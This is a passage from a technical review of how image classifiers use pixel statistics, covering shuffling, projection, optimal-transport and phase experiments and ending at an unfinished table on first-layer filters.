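Shuffling the pixels did less harm when the images were in colour. Networks given only one colour channel lost about 2% accuracy on ordinary images and considerably more on shuffled ones. Ivan concludes that the convolutional network also uses relations between colours, which shuffling preserves because it keeps each pixel's three values together.

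Ivan also replaced all the convolutional layers with two layers of dilated filters, which sample pixels at intervals instead of side by side. Each filter had 4 by 4 weights spaced four pixels apart, so it spanned 13 pixels in each direction. This network reached 62% accuracy on shuffled CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 57.3% for the standard design. A single layer of 8-by-8 filters did not exceed 60%, and stacking extra fully connected layers did not exceed 62%.

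Ivan attributes the dilated network's improvement to its wider filters, arguing that they are more likely to detect the long-range correlations that shuffling makes out of short-range ones. But after a completely random shuffle, two pixels four apart are no more likely than two adjacent pixels to have been neighbours originally. And the relation between pixels a given distance apart varies across the image, whereas a filter applies the same weights everywhere. The dilated network also had far fewer convolutional layers, which may explain the improvement better than filter width does.

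### Vision transformers and full rotations

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, multiplies every patch by the same matrix of weights (the patch embedding), and adds a vector that marks the patch's position. Later layers can combine any patch with any other. If the position vectors start out random and the network learns them, reordering every image's patches in the same way makes no difference on average.

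*Vision Transformers provably learn spatial structure* (2022) tested the effect of rearranging square blocks of various sizes in images from CIFAR-100, a 100-class companion to CIFAR-10. A transformer with patches of 2 by 2 pixels did equally well on the original and rearranged images, while two convolutional networks were very sensitive to the rearrangement.

Shuffling the pixels inside the patches makes no difference either, provided that every patch gets the same shuffle. If P is the shuffle and E the patch embedding, a network with the embedding EPᵀ turns the shuffled patch Px into

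EPᵀPx = Ex,

exactly what the original network computes from the original patch. *Privacy-Preserving Object Detection for Vision Transformer-Based Models* (2026) uses a trick of this kind as encryption. The owner of a trained transformer permutes its patch embedding with a secret key, and a cloud server can then process encrypted pictures without having the originals.

The same algebra holds for any rotation of the patch, because it only requires P to be orthogonal. The proof for fully connected networks also applies to training by gradient descent if the embedding's starting weights are isotropic. The embedding is fully connected within a patch, so the pixels affect its updates only through the inner products between patches.

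When pixels are shuffled across the whole image, each patch contains pixels from all over it, and no single embedding suits every patch. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) tested such shuffles on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, by swapping pairs of pixels up to a set distance apart before cutting the images into patches. It concludes that dividing images into patches builds in a stronger assumption of locality than the position vectors do. Treating every pixel as its own patch removes this assumption, but the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of patches.

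*MLP-Mixer* (2021) reports results for a related network, which also applies the same weights to every patch. Reordering the patches and shuffling the pixels within every patch in the same way did not reduce its accuracy. Shuffling the pixels across the whole image reduced its ImageNet accuracy by about 45%, and that of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, by about 75%.

More recent results come from papers on other subjects. *Position* (2025), a paper on measures meant to predict how well networks generalise, includes a ResNet-50 trained on 10,000 MNIST images. With Adam and the most accurate checkpoint, the test error was 1.4% on the original images and 4.1% when every image was shuffled in the same way. Giving each image its own shuffle raised the error to 43.7%. Separate shuffles leave the classifier with only the pixel values in each image, in no useful order. They are not a rotation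 of the dataset, because different images go through different maps.

*REOrdering Patches Improves Vision Models* (2025) also found that a changing patch order did much more harm than a fixed one. It trained Transformer-XL, a transformer that processes its input in sequence, on ImageNet. With a new random order for every training batch, accuracy was 39.1%, about 15 points lower than with the worst fixed order.

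A search found no results from 2025 or 2026 for convolutional networks or vision transformers trained on fully rotated photographs, though some may exist. A full random rotation would probably reduce a convolutional network's accuracy at least as much as a shuffle, because it also mixes the colours and leaves no coordinate that belongs to a single pixel.

### What the loss reveals

Convolutional layers are designed for images in which nearby pixels are related and the same relations recur across the image. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way removes both properties, so the drop in accuracy measures how much the architecture benefited from them.

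The drop in accuracy does not show which features a network learned. If one network recognises cats by the outline of their ears and another by the texture of their fur, both architectures would do worse when trained on shuffled images, because outlines and textures both depend on relations between neighbouring pixels. The drop also doesn't separate the effect of covariances from that of higher-order statistics, because shuffling preserves both but moves related pixels too far apart for a small filter to detect how they are related.

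### Keeping only some of the coordinates

A projection, unlike a rotation, removes information. The experimenter rotates each image into a chosen basis, sets some coordinates to zero, and usually rotates back to get a picture again. If the columns of U_S are the basis vectors to keep, the projected image is U_S U_Sᵀx. In the two-pixel example, keeping only brightness turns (1.0, 0.8) into (0.9, 0.9), and keeping only contrast turns it into (0.1, −0.1). A classifier trained on projected images can use only the remaining coordinates, so its accuracy gives a lower limit on how much information they contain about the class.

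Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, trained a ResNet-9, a small convolutional network, on projections of several image collections. They sorted the principal components by variance and kept either the strongest ones, up to a chosen share of the total variance, or the faintest ones. On TinyImageNet, a set of 64-by-64 photographs in 200 classes, the network reached 45% accuracy with the components that hold the top 90% of the variance. With the components that hold the bottom 20%, it reached 55%. (These two sets overlap, because the shares add up to 110%.)

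Balestriero and LeCun repeated the comparison at several cut-offs, with and without randomly altering the training images. The faint components gave higher accuracy than the strong ones at every cut-off, except on datasets of images without backgrounds. Images limited to the top 75% of the variance contain mostly low frequencies, which they judge insufficient to identify the object shown.

They wanted to explain why networks trained to reconstruct images often learn poor features for classification. Reconstruction error depends mostly on the strong components, so a network learns those first. It learns the components useful for classification last if those are the faint ones.

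Ramesh, Bisulco and colleagues (2024) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data*. They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet after projecting the images onto bands of the spectrum. A band is a run of components with similar variance in the principal-component basis, a ring of similar frequencies in the Fourier basis, and a set of patterns of similar size in the wavelet basis. Some networks received a single band, and others everything below or above a cut-off.

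On CIFAR-10, the strongest principal components were the most useful. Accuracy fell as the components got weaker, but even the weakest band gave 20%, twice the chance level. PCA would have taken too much computation on ImageNet, so the experimenters used frequencies and wavelets instead. Every frequency band gave more than 60% accuracy. The band from 30 to 45 cycles gave about 65%, although a person can't recognise the pictures in it. In tasks such as estimating depth and motion, networks had low errors even with a few randomly chosen frequency bands that together held less than 20% of the power.

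Ramesh and colleagues found that the signal exceeded the estimated noise even in the faintest principal component of M3ED, a collection of outdoor scenes recorded from cars and other vehicles. They estimated the noise from uniform areas of the pictures. They also computed principal components from different random samples of CIFAR-10 and found that corresponding bands spanned similar subspaces, with closer agreement at the strong end of the spectrum.

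### Equal variance or equal numbers

Balestriero and LeCun chose their components by share of variance, while Ramesh and colleagues divided the spectrum into PCA bands with equal numbers of components.

Kühn and Rosenow found that 100 of the 3,072 directions in CIFAR-10 hold 90% of the variance. The other 2,972 share the remaining 10%, so the 100 directions with the least variance hold at most 0.34% of the total.

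| How the experimenter divides CIFAR-10 | Strong part | Faint part |
|---|---|---|
| By share of variance, at 90% | 100 directions, 90% of the variance | 2,972 directions, 10% of the variance |
| By number, 100 directions each | 100 directions, 90% of the variance | 100 directions, at most 0.34% of the variance |

When the cut is at 90% of the variance, the faint part has about 30 times as many directions as the strong part, so it provides far more separate measurements of each picture, including nearly all the fine detail. When each part has 100 directions, the strong part has every advantage.

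Ramesh and colleagues explain the discrepancy in the same way. They point out that, starting from the faint end, it takes nearly all the eigenvectors to match the strong end's share of the variance, so their numerical results do not contradict those of Balestriero and LeCun. A few strong components can reveal more about the class than the same number of faint ones, even though thousands of faint ones together reveal more than a few strong ones.

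An experimenter comparing separate bands cannot match both the number of components and their variance, because the components differ in variance by definition. Matching the number is usually better, because rescaling can restore lost variance (though it also amplifies noise) but not missing coordinates.

The Fourier results have the same complication, because the ring from 30 to 45 cycles contains about five times as many patterns as the disc from 0 to 15. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was largely the same for all the frequency bands but fell across the PCA bands. A likely reason is that the higher frequency bands contain more patterns.

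(Ramesh and colleagues count only 5 components for 90% of CIFAR-10's variance, rather than 100. A count that low would fit images that still contained their mean, although the paper describes subtracting it. If 5 is right, the imbalance is even greater, with 3,067 components on the faint side.)

Balestriero and LeCun also made one measurement based on the number of components instead of variance. They calculated how much of the labels a linear model can fit from the strongest k components, as a fraction of what it can fit from all of them. For pictures without backgrounds, a fifth of the components was enough for a close fit. For TinyImageNet, the fraction rose in proportion to k, as if every component were equally useful. Part of that rise may be noise, because they measured the fit to the training labels, and even a useless component fits some of those by chance.

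### The redundancy objection

If many separate subspaces each contain enough information to classify an image, a classifier's success on one of them does not show that a network trained on full images uses that subspace.

Suppose the label y is +1 or −1, and each image has two coordinates, 10y and 0.1y. Either coordinate determines the label, so a linear model trained on either one alone can be perfect. If gradient descent trains a linear model on both, starting from zero weights, every gradient is a multiple of (10, 0.1), so the final weights are too. To fit the labels exactly, they must be (10, 0.1)/100.01. The first coordinate then contributes 0.9999 of the output and the second only 0.0001, even though the second alone is enough to determine the label.

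The objection applies to both projection studies. A ResNet-9 trained on complete pictures may not rely on the faint components of TinyImageNet, even though training on those components alone gives 55% accuracy. Similarly, the 65% accuracy from one band of frequencies in ImageNet does not show that a network trained on complete pictures relies on that band.

Training on separate bands can also make a band look less important than it is. For example, the label might be whether two coordinates from different bands have the same sign. If the signs are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, a classifier that receives both coordinates can be perfect, but one that receives only one of them can do no better than chance.

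Ramesh and colleagues used partial information decomposition to try to measure how much the bands overlap. This method divides the information that two bands give about the label into four parts: redundant information that either band provides, information unique to the first band, information unique to the second, and synergistic information available only from both together. They found a lot of redundant and synergistic information, and very little unique information outside the strongest components.

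This finding depends heavily on the definition of redundancy. The calculation treats images and labels as jointly Gaussian and defines redundancy as the smaller of the amounts of information that the two bands give separately. The less informative band therefore never has any unique information. For example, the classes could be red circles, red squares, blue circles and blue squares, all equally common, with one band showing only colour and the other only shape. Each band gives one bit, so the formula counts one bit as redundant, even though the bands share no information.

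The training results are stronger evidence of redundancy. Networks did well on many bands that overlapped little or not at all, and each additional band in the input improved accuracy less than the one before.

### Testing the full-image network on the same projections

Training a network on full images and testing it on the projections can answer the redundancy objection. Ramesh and colleagues did this with the same bands. When they removed the lower bands from the test images, accuracy fell to chance on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On ImageNet, accuracy was 0.1% without the frequencies below 30 cycles, whereas a network trained on the band from 30 to 45 cycles had reached about 65%. The high frequencies therefore contained plenty of information about the class, but the network trained on full images could not classify pictures from them alone.

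For depth, motion and pixel-by-pixel object labelling, the experimenters tested the full-image network on each frequency band and compared it with a network trained on that band. The full-image network fell further behind at higher frequencies.

One possible explanation is that gradient descent learns the strong components of the images first. In all these tasks, the largest eigenvalue of the images was more than a million times the smallest, so gradient descent can fit most of the labels before it has learned much from the faint components. If the faint components mostly repeat the same information as the strong ones, little error remains to drive further learning.

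Ramesh and colleagues conclude that trained networks largely ignore the faint components, but their test supports only the narrower claim that the networks fail when given those components alone. The failure could be due to low contrast, since a picture without its low frequencies has much less contrast than any training picture. Rescaling the projected pictures to their original contrast would help check this.

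The faint components might also matter in combination with the strong ones. Ramesh and colleagues estimated Shapley values for bands of components in CIFAR-10. A band's Shapley value is the gain in accuracy from adding that band, averaged over all combinations of the other bands. The strongest components had the highest values, but the faint ones were also necessary for classification.

Balestriero and LeCun tested each ResNet-9 on the same projection it was trained on, so the accuracies don't show which components a ResNet-9 trained on complete images would use.

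## Testing classifiers on images with edited statistics

Removing components from a photograph removes contrast and detail as well as information about the class, so a trained network can misclassify the result for several reasons. A more selective edit keeps every coordinate and gives the images of one class, such as cats, the mean and covariance of another, such as dogs. If a network trained on ordinary photographs then labels the edited cats as dogs, its answers depend on those low-order statistics. If it still labels them as cats, it must be using something the edit preserved.

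### Whitening, rotation and colouring

Call the source class P and the target class Q, with means μ_P and μ_Q and covariance matrices Σ_P and Σ_Q. A linear edit replaces each source image x with

A(x − μ_P) + μ_Q.

The edited class has mean μ_Q whatever A is. Its covariance matrix is AΣ_PAᵀ, so A must satisfy AΣ_PAᵀ = Σ_Q. To find all the matrices that do, assume that both covariance matrices are invertible and define

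R = Σ_Q^(−1/2) A Σ_P^(1/2).

Then RRᵀ = Σ_Q^(−1/2) (AΣ_PAᵀ) Σ_Q^(−1/2) = Σ_Q^(−1/2) Σ_Q Σ_Q^(−1/2) = I, so R is orthogonal. Solving for A gives

A = Σ_Q^(1/2) R Σ_P^(−1/2).

The formula, read from right to left, whitens the source class with ZCA, rotates it, and colours it with the target covariance. Any orthogonal R produces the target covariance, so the covariance does not determine the rotation. For images with 3,072 values, the rotation has 4,717,056 free parameters, almost as many as the target covariance matrix has distinct entries (4,720,128).

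The choice of R changes the higher-order statistics of the edited images, because a linear map multiplies a cumulant tensor by the map's matrix along each index. However, if the source class is spherical after whitening, as it is for a Gaussian or a Gaussian with a random scale, the edited images have the same statistics for every R.

We can show this with two pixels. The source class is the earlier Laplace mixture with correlation 0.9, and the target class has variance 1 and correlation 0.5.

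| Free rotation | (1.0, 0.8) becomes | Correlation | Excess kurtosis of each pixel | Average squared distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 degrees | (1.02, 0.58) | 0.5 | 2.63 and 2.63 | 0.18 |
| 15 degrees | (0.97, 0.78) | 0.5 | 3.00 and 1.88 | 0.31 |
| 45 degrees | (0.67, 1.01) | 0.5 | 1.88 and 1.88 | 1.30 |

All three edits give the same mean and covariance but different kurtosis. Mardia's kurtosis, however, stays at 14 in every row because each edit is an invertible linear map.

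### The rotation that moves images least

An experimenter who wants to disturb the images as little as possible can choose R to minimise the average squared distance between original and edited images. Apart from the distance between the two class means, which is the same for every R, this equals

tr(Σ_P) + tr(Σ_Q) − 2 tr(R Σ_P^(1/2) Σ_Q^(1/2)).

The best R makes the last trace as large as possible, and the resulting map is Gaussian optimal transport:

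A = Σ_P^(−1/2) (Σ_P^(1/2) Σ_Q Σ_P^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ_P^(−1/2).

To check that it produces the target covariance, write M for the matrix Σ_P^(1/2) Σ_Q Σ_P^(1/2). Because A is symmetric,

AΣ_PAᵀ = Σ_P^(−1/2) M^(1/2) Σ_P^(−1/2) Σ_P Σ_P^(−1/2) M^(1/2) Σ_P^(−1/2) = Σ_P^(−1/2) M Σ_P^(−1/2) = Σ_Q.

When the target covariance is the identity, the formula reduces to Σ_P^(−1/2), which is ZCA whitening. When the two classes have the same principal components, as in the two-pixel example, R is the identity and the map rescales each component. Optimal transport minimizes the average distance that images move, but a particular image can move less under a different map. For example, the image (1.0, 0.8) moves less with a rotation of 15 degrees than with optimal transport.

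Despite its name, the map is optimal for any source class with finite variances, not only Gaussian ones. Its output is Gaussian only if the source class is. The edited cat images have the mean and covariance of dogs, but their higher-order cumulants generally match neither class.

### What it means to use a statistic

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, used this map to test image classifiers at many points during training. They proposed two criteria for a network that uses statistics only up to order k:

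1. Giving images of class A the low-order statistics of class B should make the network treat them as class B.
2. Deleting the information in the higher-order statistics should not reduce the network's accuracy.

They wanted to test the hypothesis that networks learn to use the mean first, then the covariance, and higher orders later. They motivate it with a Taylor expansion of the loss L around the mean image. For a single pixel x with mean μ, the average loss is

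E[L(x)] = L(μ) + ½ L″(μ) E[(x − μ)²] + ⅙ L‴(μ) E[(x − μ)³] + …

With many pixels, each term becomes a sum over products of pixels. The average loss is then a weighted sum of the moments of the test images, and the weights come from the derivatives of the loss at the mean image. If the terms up to order k account for nearly all the loss, the network is sensitive only to moments up to order k.

At the start of training, the low-order terms should dominate. For a pixel spread evenly between 0 and 1, the second-order term is about 0.042 times the second derivative, while the fourth-order term is only about 0.0005 times the fourth derivative. Gradient descent reduces the loss most easily through the large terms, so it should fit those first. Later, the derivatives become correlated with the moments of the training data, and the higher-order terms can grow.

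This makes the hypothesis plausible but does not prove it. An image with 3,072 values has about 4.7 million distinct second-order moments and 3.7 trillion fourth-order ones, so their combined effect could be large even if each moment's effect is small. Belrose and colleagues expect the moments to shrink fast enough to offset their growing number when the pixels are independent, but neighbouring pixels in photographs are far from independent. The argument also assumes that the derivatives are well behaved and that the series converges. Many networks contain functions with a kink, and these have no Taylor series at the kink, although smooth functions can approximate them as closely as desired.

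### Edited photographs and synthetic samples

For the first criterion, Belrose and colleagues edited real images in three ways. Gaussian optimal transport changed the mean and covariance, using a separate map for each of the 90 ordered pairs of classes in a ten-class dataset. Quantile normalisation adjusted each pixel separately so that its histogram matched the target class's, leaving the correlations between pixels largely intact. When applied to a photograph of a Pekinese with goldfish as the target, it darkened the grass slightly and reddened the fur, but the dog remained easy to recognise. The simplest edit shifted the mean while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1.

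For the second criterion, the experimenters generated synthetic images that matched a class in certain low-order statistics and were otherwise as random as possible. They drew Gaussian samples for each class, because the Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and covariance. Some of these samples had pixel values outside the range possible in a photograph, so they also used an optimisation method to produce samples that stayed within that range and matched the first two or three orders of statistics. To test first-order statistics alone, they drew each pixel independently from its own histogram.

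Belrose and colleagues trained two recent networks, ConvNeXt V2, which is convolutional, and Swin Transformer V2, each in several sizes. They trained them for 65,536 steps on batches of 128 images, using a variant of Adam. They also trained RegNet-Y, another convolutional network, using stochastic gradient descent with momentum, to check that the results did not depend on the optimiser. The datasets were CIFAR-10, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, a collection of photographed house numbers, and CIFARNet, a new set of 200,000 photographs of 64 by 64 pixels in ten classes similar to CIFAR-10's.

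### Early sensitivity and later decline

The experimenters counted an answer on an edited image as correct if it named the target class. Random guessing would score 10%, and a network that recognised every source class would score zero. On CIFAR-10, all the networks scored well above 10% early in training. ConvNeXt labelled more than 40% of the second-order edits as the target class after 1,024 steps, or about two and a half passes through the training images. Sensitivity to quantile normalisation peaked earlier, at around 512 steps.

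The 40% is hard to judge without the accuracy on unedited photographs at the same step, because we can't expect a network that still misclassifies many ordinary images to label every edited one as the target. The second-order edit also changes the mean as well as the covariance, so only the difference between the results of second-order and first-order edits can be attributed to the covariance.

The synthetic samples gave the same order, with accuracy on independent-pixel samples peaking earlier and lower than accuracy on Gaussian samples. On some datasets, some networks were briefly more accurate on the independent-pixel samples than on real validation images. This is probably because independent deviations from the class mean largely cancel when a network sums thousands of pixels, whereas in a photograph whole regions are brighter or darker than average together.

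By the end of training, the networks had become much less sensitive to low-order statistics, and their accuracy was often below chance. The decline was slight for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where the mean and covariance already determine much of what the images look like. Range-constrained samples of handwritten digits were clearly recognisable, while samples of CIFAR-10 classes looked nothing like the objects. House numbers were an exception in that no network exceeded chance on the first-order synthetic samples, which Belrose and colleagues attribute to the variety of colours, fonts and backgrounds. Network size made very little difference on any dataset.

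### Training on copies and testing on photographs

In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) had earlier done the reverse, training networks on synthetic copies of CIFAR-10 and testing them on the real images. The simplest copies were Gaussian samples with the mean, or the mean and covariance, of each class. For a closer copy, they trained ten generative adversarial networks, one per class, in which one network learns to produce images that another cannot distinguish from real ones. The closest copy was cifar5m, a set of images that other researchers had made with a diffusion model, which turns noise into images in many small steps.

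The edited copies could not add one order of statistics at a time, because a distribution with any non-zero cumulant beyond the second has infinitely many. Only the mean, or the mean and covariance, can be non-zero on their own. No copy can therefore match the first three orders and have zeros for all the rest.

The experimenters trained a ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on each training set from the same initial weights and tracked its accuracy on real CIFAR-10 test images.

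| Training images | Steps for which accuracy matched training on real images |
|---|---|
| Gaussian, with the mean and covariance of each class | About 50 |
| Generative adversarial networks | About 1,000 |
| Diffusion model (cifar5m) | About 2,000 |

For the first 50 steps, or about 6,400 images, a network trained only on Gaussian noise did as well on photographs as one trained on photographs. The same order appeared in a fully connected network, two other convolutional networks and a vision transformer. It also appeared in a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet, so starting from random weights can't alone explain it.

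The fully connected network eventually did better on real images when trained on Gaussian samples than when trained on the adversarial networks' images. Refinetti and colleagues suggest that for such a network, accurate means and covariances matter more than the higher-order statistics that the generators add. LeNet, a small convolutional network, did better when trained on the adversarial networks' images.

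They also worked out the order of learning for a single neuron, which separates two classes with a straight boundary. Its weights first line up with m, the difference between the class means. The weights then move towards Σ_W⁻¹m, where Σ_W is the covariance within the classes, and finally fourth-order cumulants turn them further. The boundary remains straight, so learning higher-order statistics does not require a more complicated decision rule.

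Belrose and colleagues reversed the design so that they could examine the network of interest itself. In the earlier experiment, the network trained on Gaussian samples was a different network from the one trained on photographs, and two networks can be equally accurate without giving the same answers. With a transport edit, researchers can test one network at every stage of its training and predict a particular wrong answer, the target class. The drawback is that the test images are artificial, whereas Refinetti and colleagues tested every network on real photographs.

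The step counts of the two studies are not comparable. Belrose and colleagues used a different optimiser and raised its learning rate gradually over the first 2,000 steps, so sensitivity to second-order edits peaked before the rate reached its maximum. The studies also measured different things. The 50 steps mark when means and covariances no longer account for all of the network's accuracy, while the peak at 1,024 steps marks when they influence its answers most. A network can rely heavily on covariances while already using some higher-order structure.

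### Amplitude and phase

The Fourier basis offers another way to separate the two kinds of statistics. If a collection of images has the same statistics at every position, its covariance matrix depends only on the amplitudes of the striped patterns. Changing the phases then affects only the higher-order statistics, as long as the statistics remain the same at every position. In *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026) trained a small fully connected network to distinguish photographs of cotton and lace, using greyscale patches of 16 by 16 pixels. They tested it on ordinary patches and on patches whose phases they had swapped between the two classes.

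The test exchanges the phases of patches from real photographs, leaving the amplitudes of every patch unchanged. When the network first began to learn, it did about equally well on the exchanged and ordinary patches, so it was relying on amplitudes. Later it did worse on the exchanged patches, which means it had begun to use the phases.

However, amplitudes can carry higher-order information, although phases carry no covariance information. The Gaussian vector with a random scale, used earlier as a rough model of small patches, can have heavy tails even when its phases are completely random, because all its amplitudes rise and fall together. A network that ignores phases might therefore be using differences in how much contrast varies, which is a higher-order statistic.

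Ricci and colleagues also trained networks on altered images. In one version they set every amplitude to one, which removed amplitude differences between the classes and flattened the spectrum. In another they gave both classes the amplitudes of one class, so that only the phases distinguished the classes but the spectrum still fell with frequency as it does in photographs. Networks began learning much later with the flat spectrum. The shared spectrum sped up learning considerably, even though it contained no information about the class. The same happened with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and on photographs from ImageNet grouped into ten broad classes.

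Their theory explains the delay for a single neuron that sees each example once. When the inputs are white and only the phases differ, the neuron needs more than the order of N³ examples, where N is the number of pixel values. For a 16-by-16 patch, N³ is about 17 million, though the theorem gives only the rate of growth. With a falling spectrum, the useful phase can belong to a high-variance component. In the loss, the variance of that component multiplies the signal twice, and the number of examples needed drops to roughly the order of N. (Ricci and colleagues derive this second result but present it as a conjecture, because they did not compute the effect of random fluctuations during training.)

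Networks may do worse on whitened photographs because flattening the spectrum can slow the learning of higher-order structure as well as remove useful covariances. However, setting every amplitude to one is a stronger edit than whitening, because it flattens the spectrum of each picture instead of the average spectrum of the collection.

### Adjustable cumulants

A synthetic collection lets an experimenter set the higher-order statistics directly. Üre, Demir and Doğan (2026), in *Learning Beyond the Gaussian Data*, pass Gaussian noise z through a sum of Hermite polynomials, a standard family of polynomials that are uncorrelated with one another when the input is Gaussian. In the simplest case, each coordinate is

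c₀ + c₁z + c₂(z² − 1) + c₃(z³ − 3z).

If c₂ and c₃ are zero, the result is Gaussian. A non-zero c₂ makes the distribution lopsided, and a non-zero c₃ changes its tails. The variance, c₁² + 2c₂² + 6c₃², depends on all three coefficients, so Üre and colleagues compare each collection with a Gaussian one that has the same mean and covariance.

They trained a two-layer network to distinguish these inputs from standard Gaussian noise, then tested it on new inputs and on the matched Gaussian ones. The network relied on the mean and covariance first and used the higher-order statistics only later. They repeated the test with a generator trained to imitate the T-shirts in Fashion-MNIST. The T-shirt images in that experiment all came from the generator, so the result is evidence about image-like data, not real images.

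| Study | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Belrose and colleagues | Real | Edited real images and synthetic samples |
| Refinetti and colleagues | Real images and synthetic copies | Real |
| Ricci and colleagues, phase exchange | Real textures | Real textures, with and without exchanged phases |
| Ricci and colleagues, altered amplitudes | Real images, some with altered amplitudes | Images altered in the same way |
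| Üre and colleagues | Synthetic | Synthetic |

The same order may hold beyond classification. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) reports that networks trained to remove noise from images began to do better on real images than on a Gaussian copy only after about 1,000 training steps.

### Correlation functions as an explanation

In *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, a philosophy of science essay, Batterman and Woodward (2025) argue more broadly that networks generalise well because photographs have a particular statistical structure, and that networks classify by finding correlations among three or more pixels. They think means and pairwise correlations are enough to divide a picture into objects but not to tell a dog from a cat. They compare this to materials science, where the arrangement of a material's grains and layers, which is too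 coarse to see at the level of atoms, determines how well it conducts heat.

Their own evidence comes from MNIST digits, which they converted to black and white. They computed how often two pixels a given distance and direction apart are both white, and how often three pixels in a given arrangement are all white. The digits are easier to tell apart in the three-pixel plots than in the two-pixel plots. They rely on experiments by Refinetti and colleagues for the claim that networks use such correlations.

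The plots do not show that pairwise statistics are insufficient. Each value is an average over all positions in the image, so a two-pixel plot has only about 1,500 distinct values. The covariance matrix of the same 784 pixels has 307,720, because it also records where each pair is. Belrose and colleagues generated recognisable digits from means and covariances, which suggests that low-order statistics capture much of what identifies a digit in MNIST. Batterman and Woodward's claim fits CIFAR-10 better, since samples made in the same way looked nothing like the objects in that dataset.

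The general thesis is also hard to test unless it specifies which correlations matter. Pixel values are bounded, and the moments of a bounded distribution determine it completely. Any two classes that differ therefore differ in a moment of some order, and any successful classifier exploits such a difference, whether it recognises outlines or fur. The experiments add evidence about when during training higher-order correlations begin to matter, but they do not identify the correlations a trained network uses.

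### Unfamiliar images

A less interesting possible explanation for the late decline in sensitivity is that edited images are unlike anything in the training set, so the network responds to them erratically.

Transport edits can produce images with impossible pixel values. In the two-pixel example, moving from a correlation of 0.9 to 0.5 multiplies the contrast between the pixels by 2.24. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and both class means are 0.5, the pair (0.8, 0.2) becomes about (1.17, −0.17). Clipping these values to 1 and 0 would make the image valid, but clipping is not linear, so the edited class would no longer have the intended covariance.

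Erratic responses can't explain the early results, because ConvNeXt chose the target class more than 40% of the time, and random guessing would choose it about 10% of the time. Erratic responses could explain only the results from the later stages, when a network may have stopped using covariances or may have become so specialized to photographs that it fails on all other images.

Optimal transport moves the images as little as possible on average, which limits how strange they look. The images can still be unfamiliar, because a small change in the fine patterns that hold very little of the variance can be large compared with the normal variation in those patterns.

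Belrose and colleagues also used methods that keep every pixel within the valid range: quantile normalisation, the bounded shift and the constrained version of the synthetic samples. Sensitivity declined on these too, so values outside the range cannot be the whole explanation. But Belrose and colleagues describe no range constraint for the Gaussian transport edits, the only edits of real images that change the covariance. And a synthetic CIFAR-10 sample with valid pixel values still looks like coloured noise.

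The errors are better evidence, because accuracy clearly below chance on transport edits suggests that the network still recognises the source class. If a network recognises the source class in half of the edited images and otherwise chooses evenly among the other nine classes, it names the target class in only 5.6% of cases. A network whose answers were unrelated to the images would average 10% over all pairs of classes. Scoring the same answers against the source label as well would show whether the network still recognises the source. This is impossible for synthetic samples, which have no source image.

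Even if the network recognised the source, that would not explain why it had become insensitive to low-order statistics. Belrose and colleagues trained with RandAugment, which randomly changes training images, including their brightness, contrast and colour. A network trained this way learns to give the same answer when these properties change, so it may ignore a shift in the class mean. Repeating the experiment without these alterations would show how much of the decline they cause.

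### Varying only the rotation

The free rotation R allows a more direct control. An experimenter can vary only R while keeping the source images and the target mean and covariance fixed. If a network responds only to the mean and covariance, its accuracy should be the same for every R, so any variation must be due to something beyond the covariance.

The simplest version uses the same class as source and target, so that

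A = Σ^(1/2) R Σ^(−1/2).

When R is the identity, the images do not change. As R moves away from the identity, the class keeps its mean and covariance while its higher-order statistics change. A network early in training should still recognise the class, but one late in training should begin to fail.

Strangeness remains a problem because a larger rotation usually moves the images further. But the average squared distance moved, 2 tr(Σ) − 2 tr(RΣ), depends on R only through tr(RΣ), and many rotations share the same value of tr(RΣ). An experimenter can therefore compare rotations that move the images equally far on average. For example, a random rotation of only the 2,972 faintest directions of CIFAR-10 moves the images by an average squared distance of about a fifth of the total variance, and a smaller rotation among the strong directions can match it. If a network's accuracy differed between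 the two, the distance moved could not be the reason. The two rotations should also put a similar share of pixel values outside the valid range.

If R is a completely random rotation, whitening and rotating a photograph turns it into static. Colouring then gives the static the right covariance, so the result looks much like a Gaussian sample. Unlike Gaussian samples, these images keep the lengths of the original whitened images, which preserves the variation in contrast between photographs. Comparing a network's accuracy on these images and on true Gaussian samples would show whether the network uses that variation.

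For photographs whose statistics are nearly the same at every position, R can also shift the phase of each frequency by a random amount that is the same for every image. This rotation leaves the covariance unchanged without whitening or colouring, so it does not amplify noise. It breaks up edges by misaligning the stripes that make them up. Ricci and colleagues used a similar phase exchange, but they took the new phases from individual images of the other class, so their method is not a single linear map.

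Belrose and colleagues did not run the control with a free rotation, and it is unclear whether anyone else has.

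## Measuring the learned features directly

In the experiments so far, researchers inferred a network's features from its accuracy. They can also examine the network itself by reading its weights or recording its activations, the values its units take when it processes an image. The first layer is the easiest to examine because its weights apply directly to pixels.

### Filter energy in the first layer

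The first layer of a convolutional network has K filters. Each filter is a small grid of weights w_k, which the layer multiplies with every patch of the image. Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, measured how strongly such filters respond to each principal component uᵢ of the image patches:

eᵢ² = (1/K) Σ (w_kᵀuᵢ)²,

where the sum runs over the K filters. The list of all the eᵢ is the energy profile. The principal components of patches are close to sinusoids, so the profile shows which frequencies the layer is sensitive to.

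For the pair of pixels with correlation 0.9, a filter that copies one pixel has a sensitivity of 0.71 to both brightness and contrast, so its profile is flat. Each of the two ZCA whitening filters has a sensitivity of 0.51 to brightness and 2.24 to contrast.

Chowers and Weiss trained two convolutional networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. The filters had 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, so each profile has 27 values. The table gives the correlations between profiles. All rows are for VGG11 except the third, which compares it with ResNet-18.

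| Profiles compared | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
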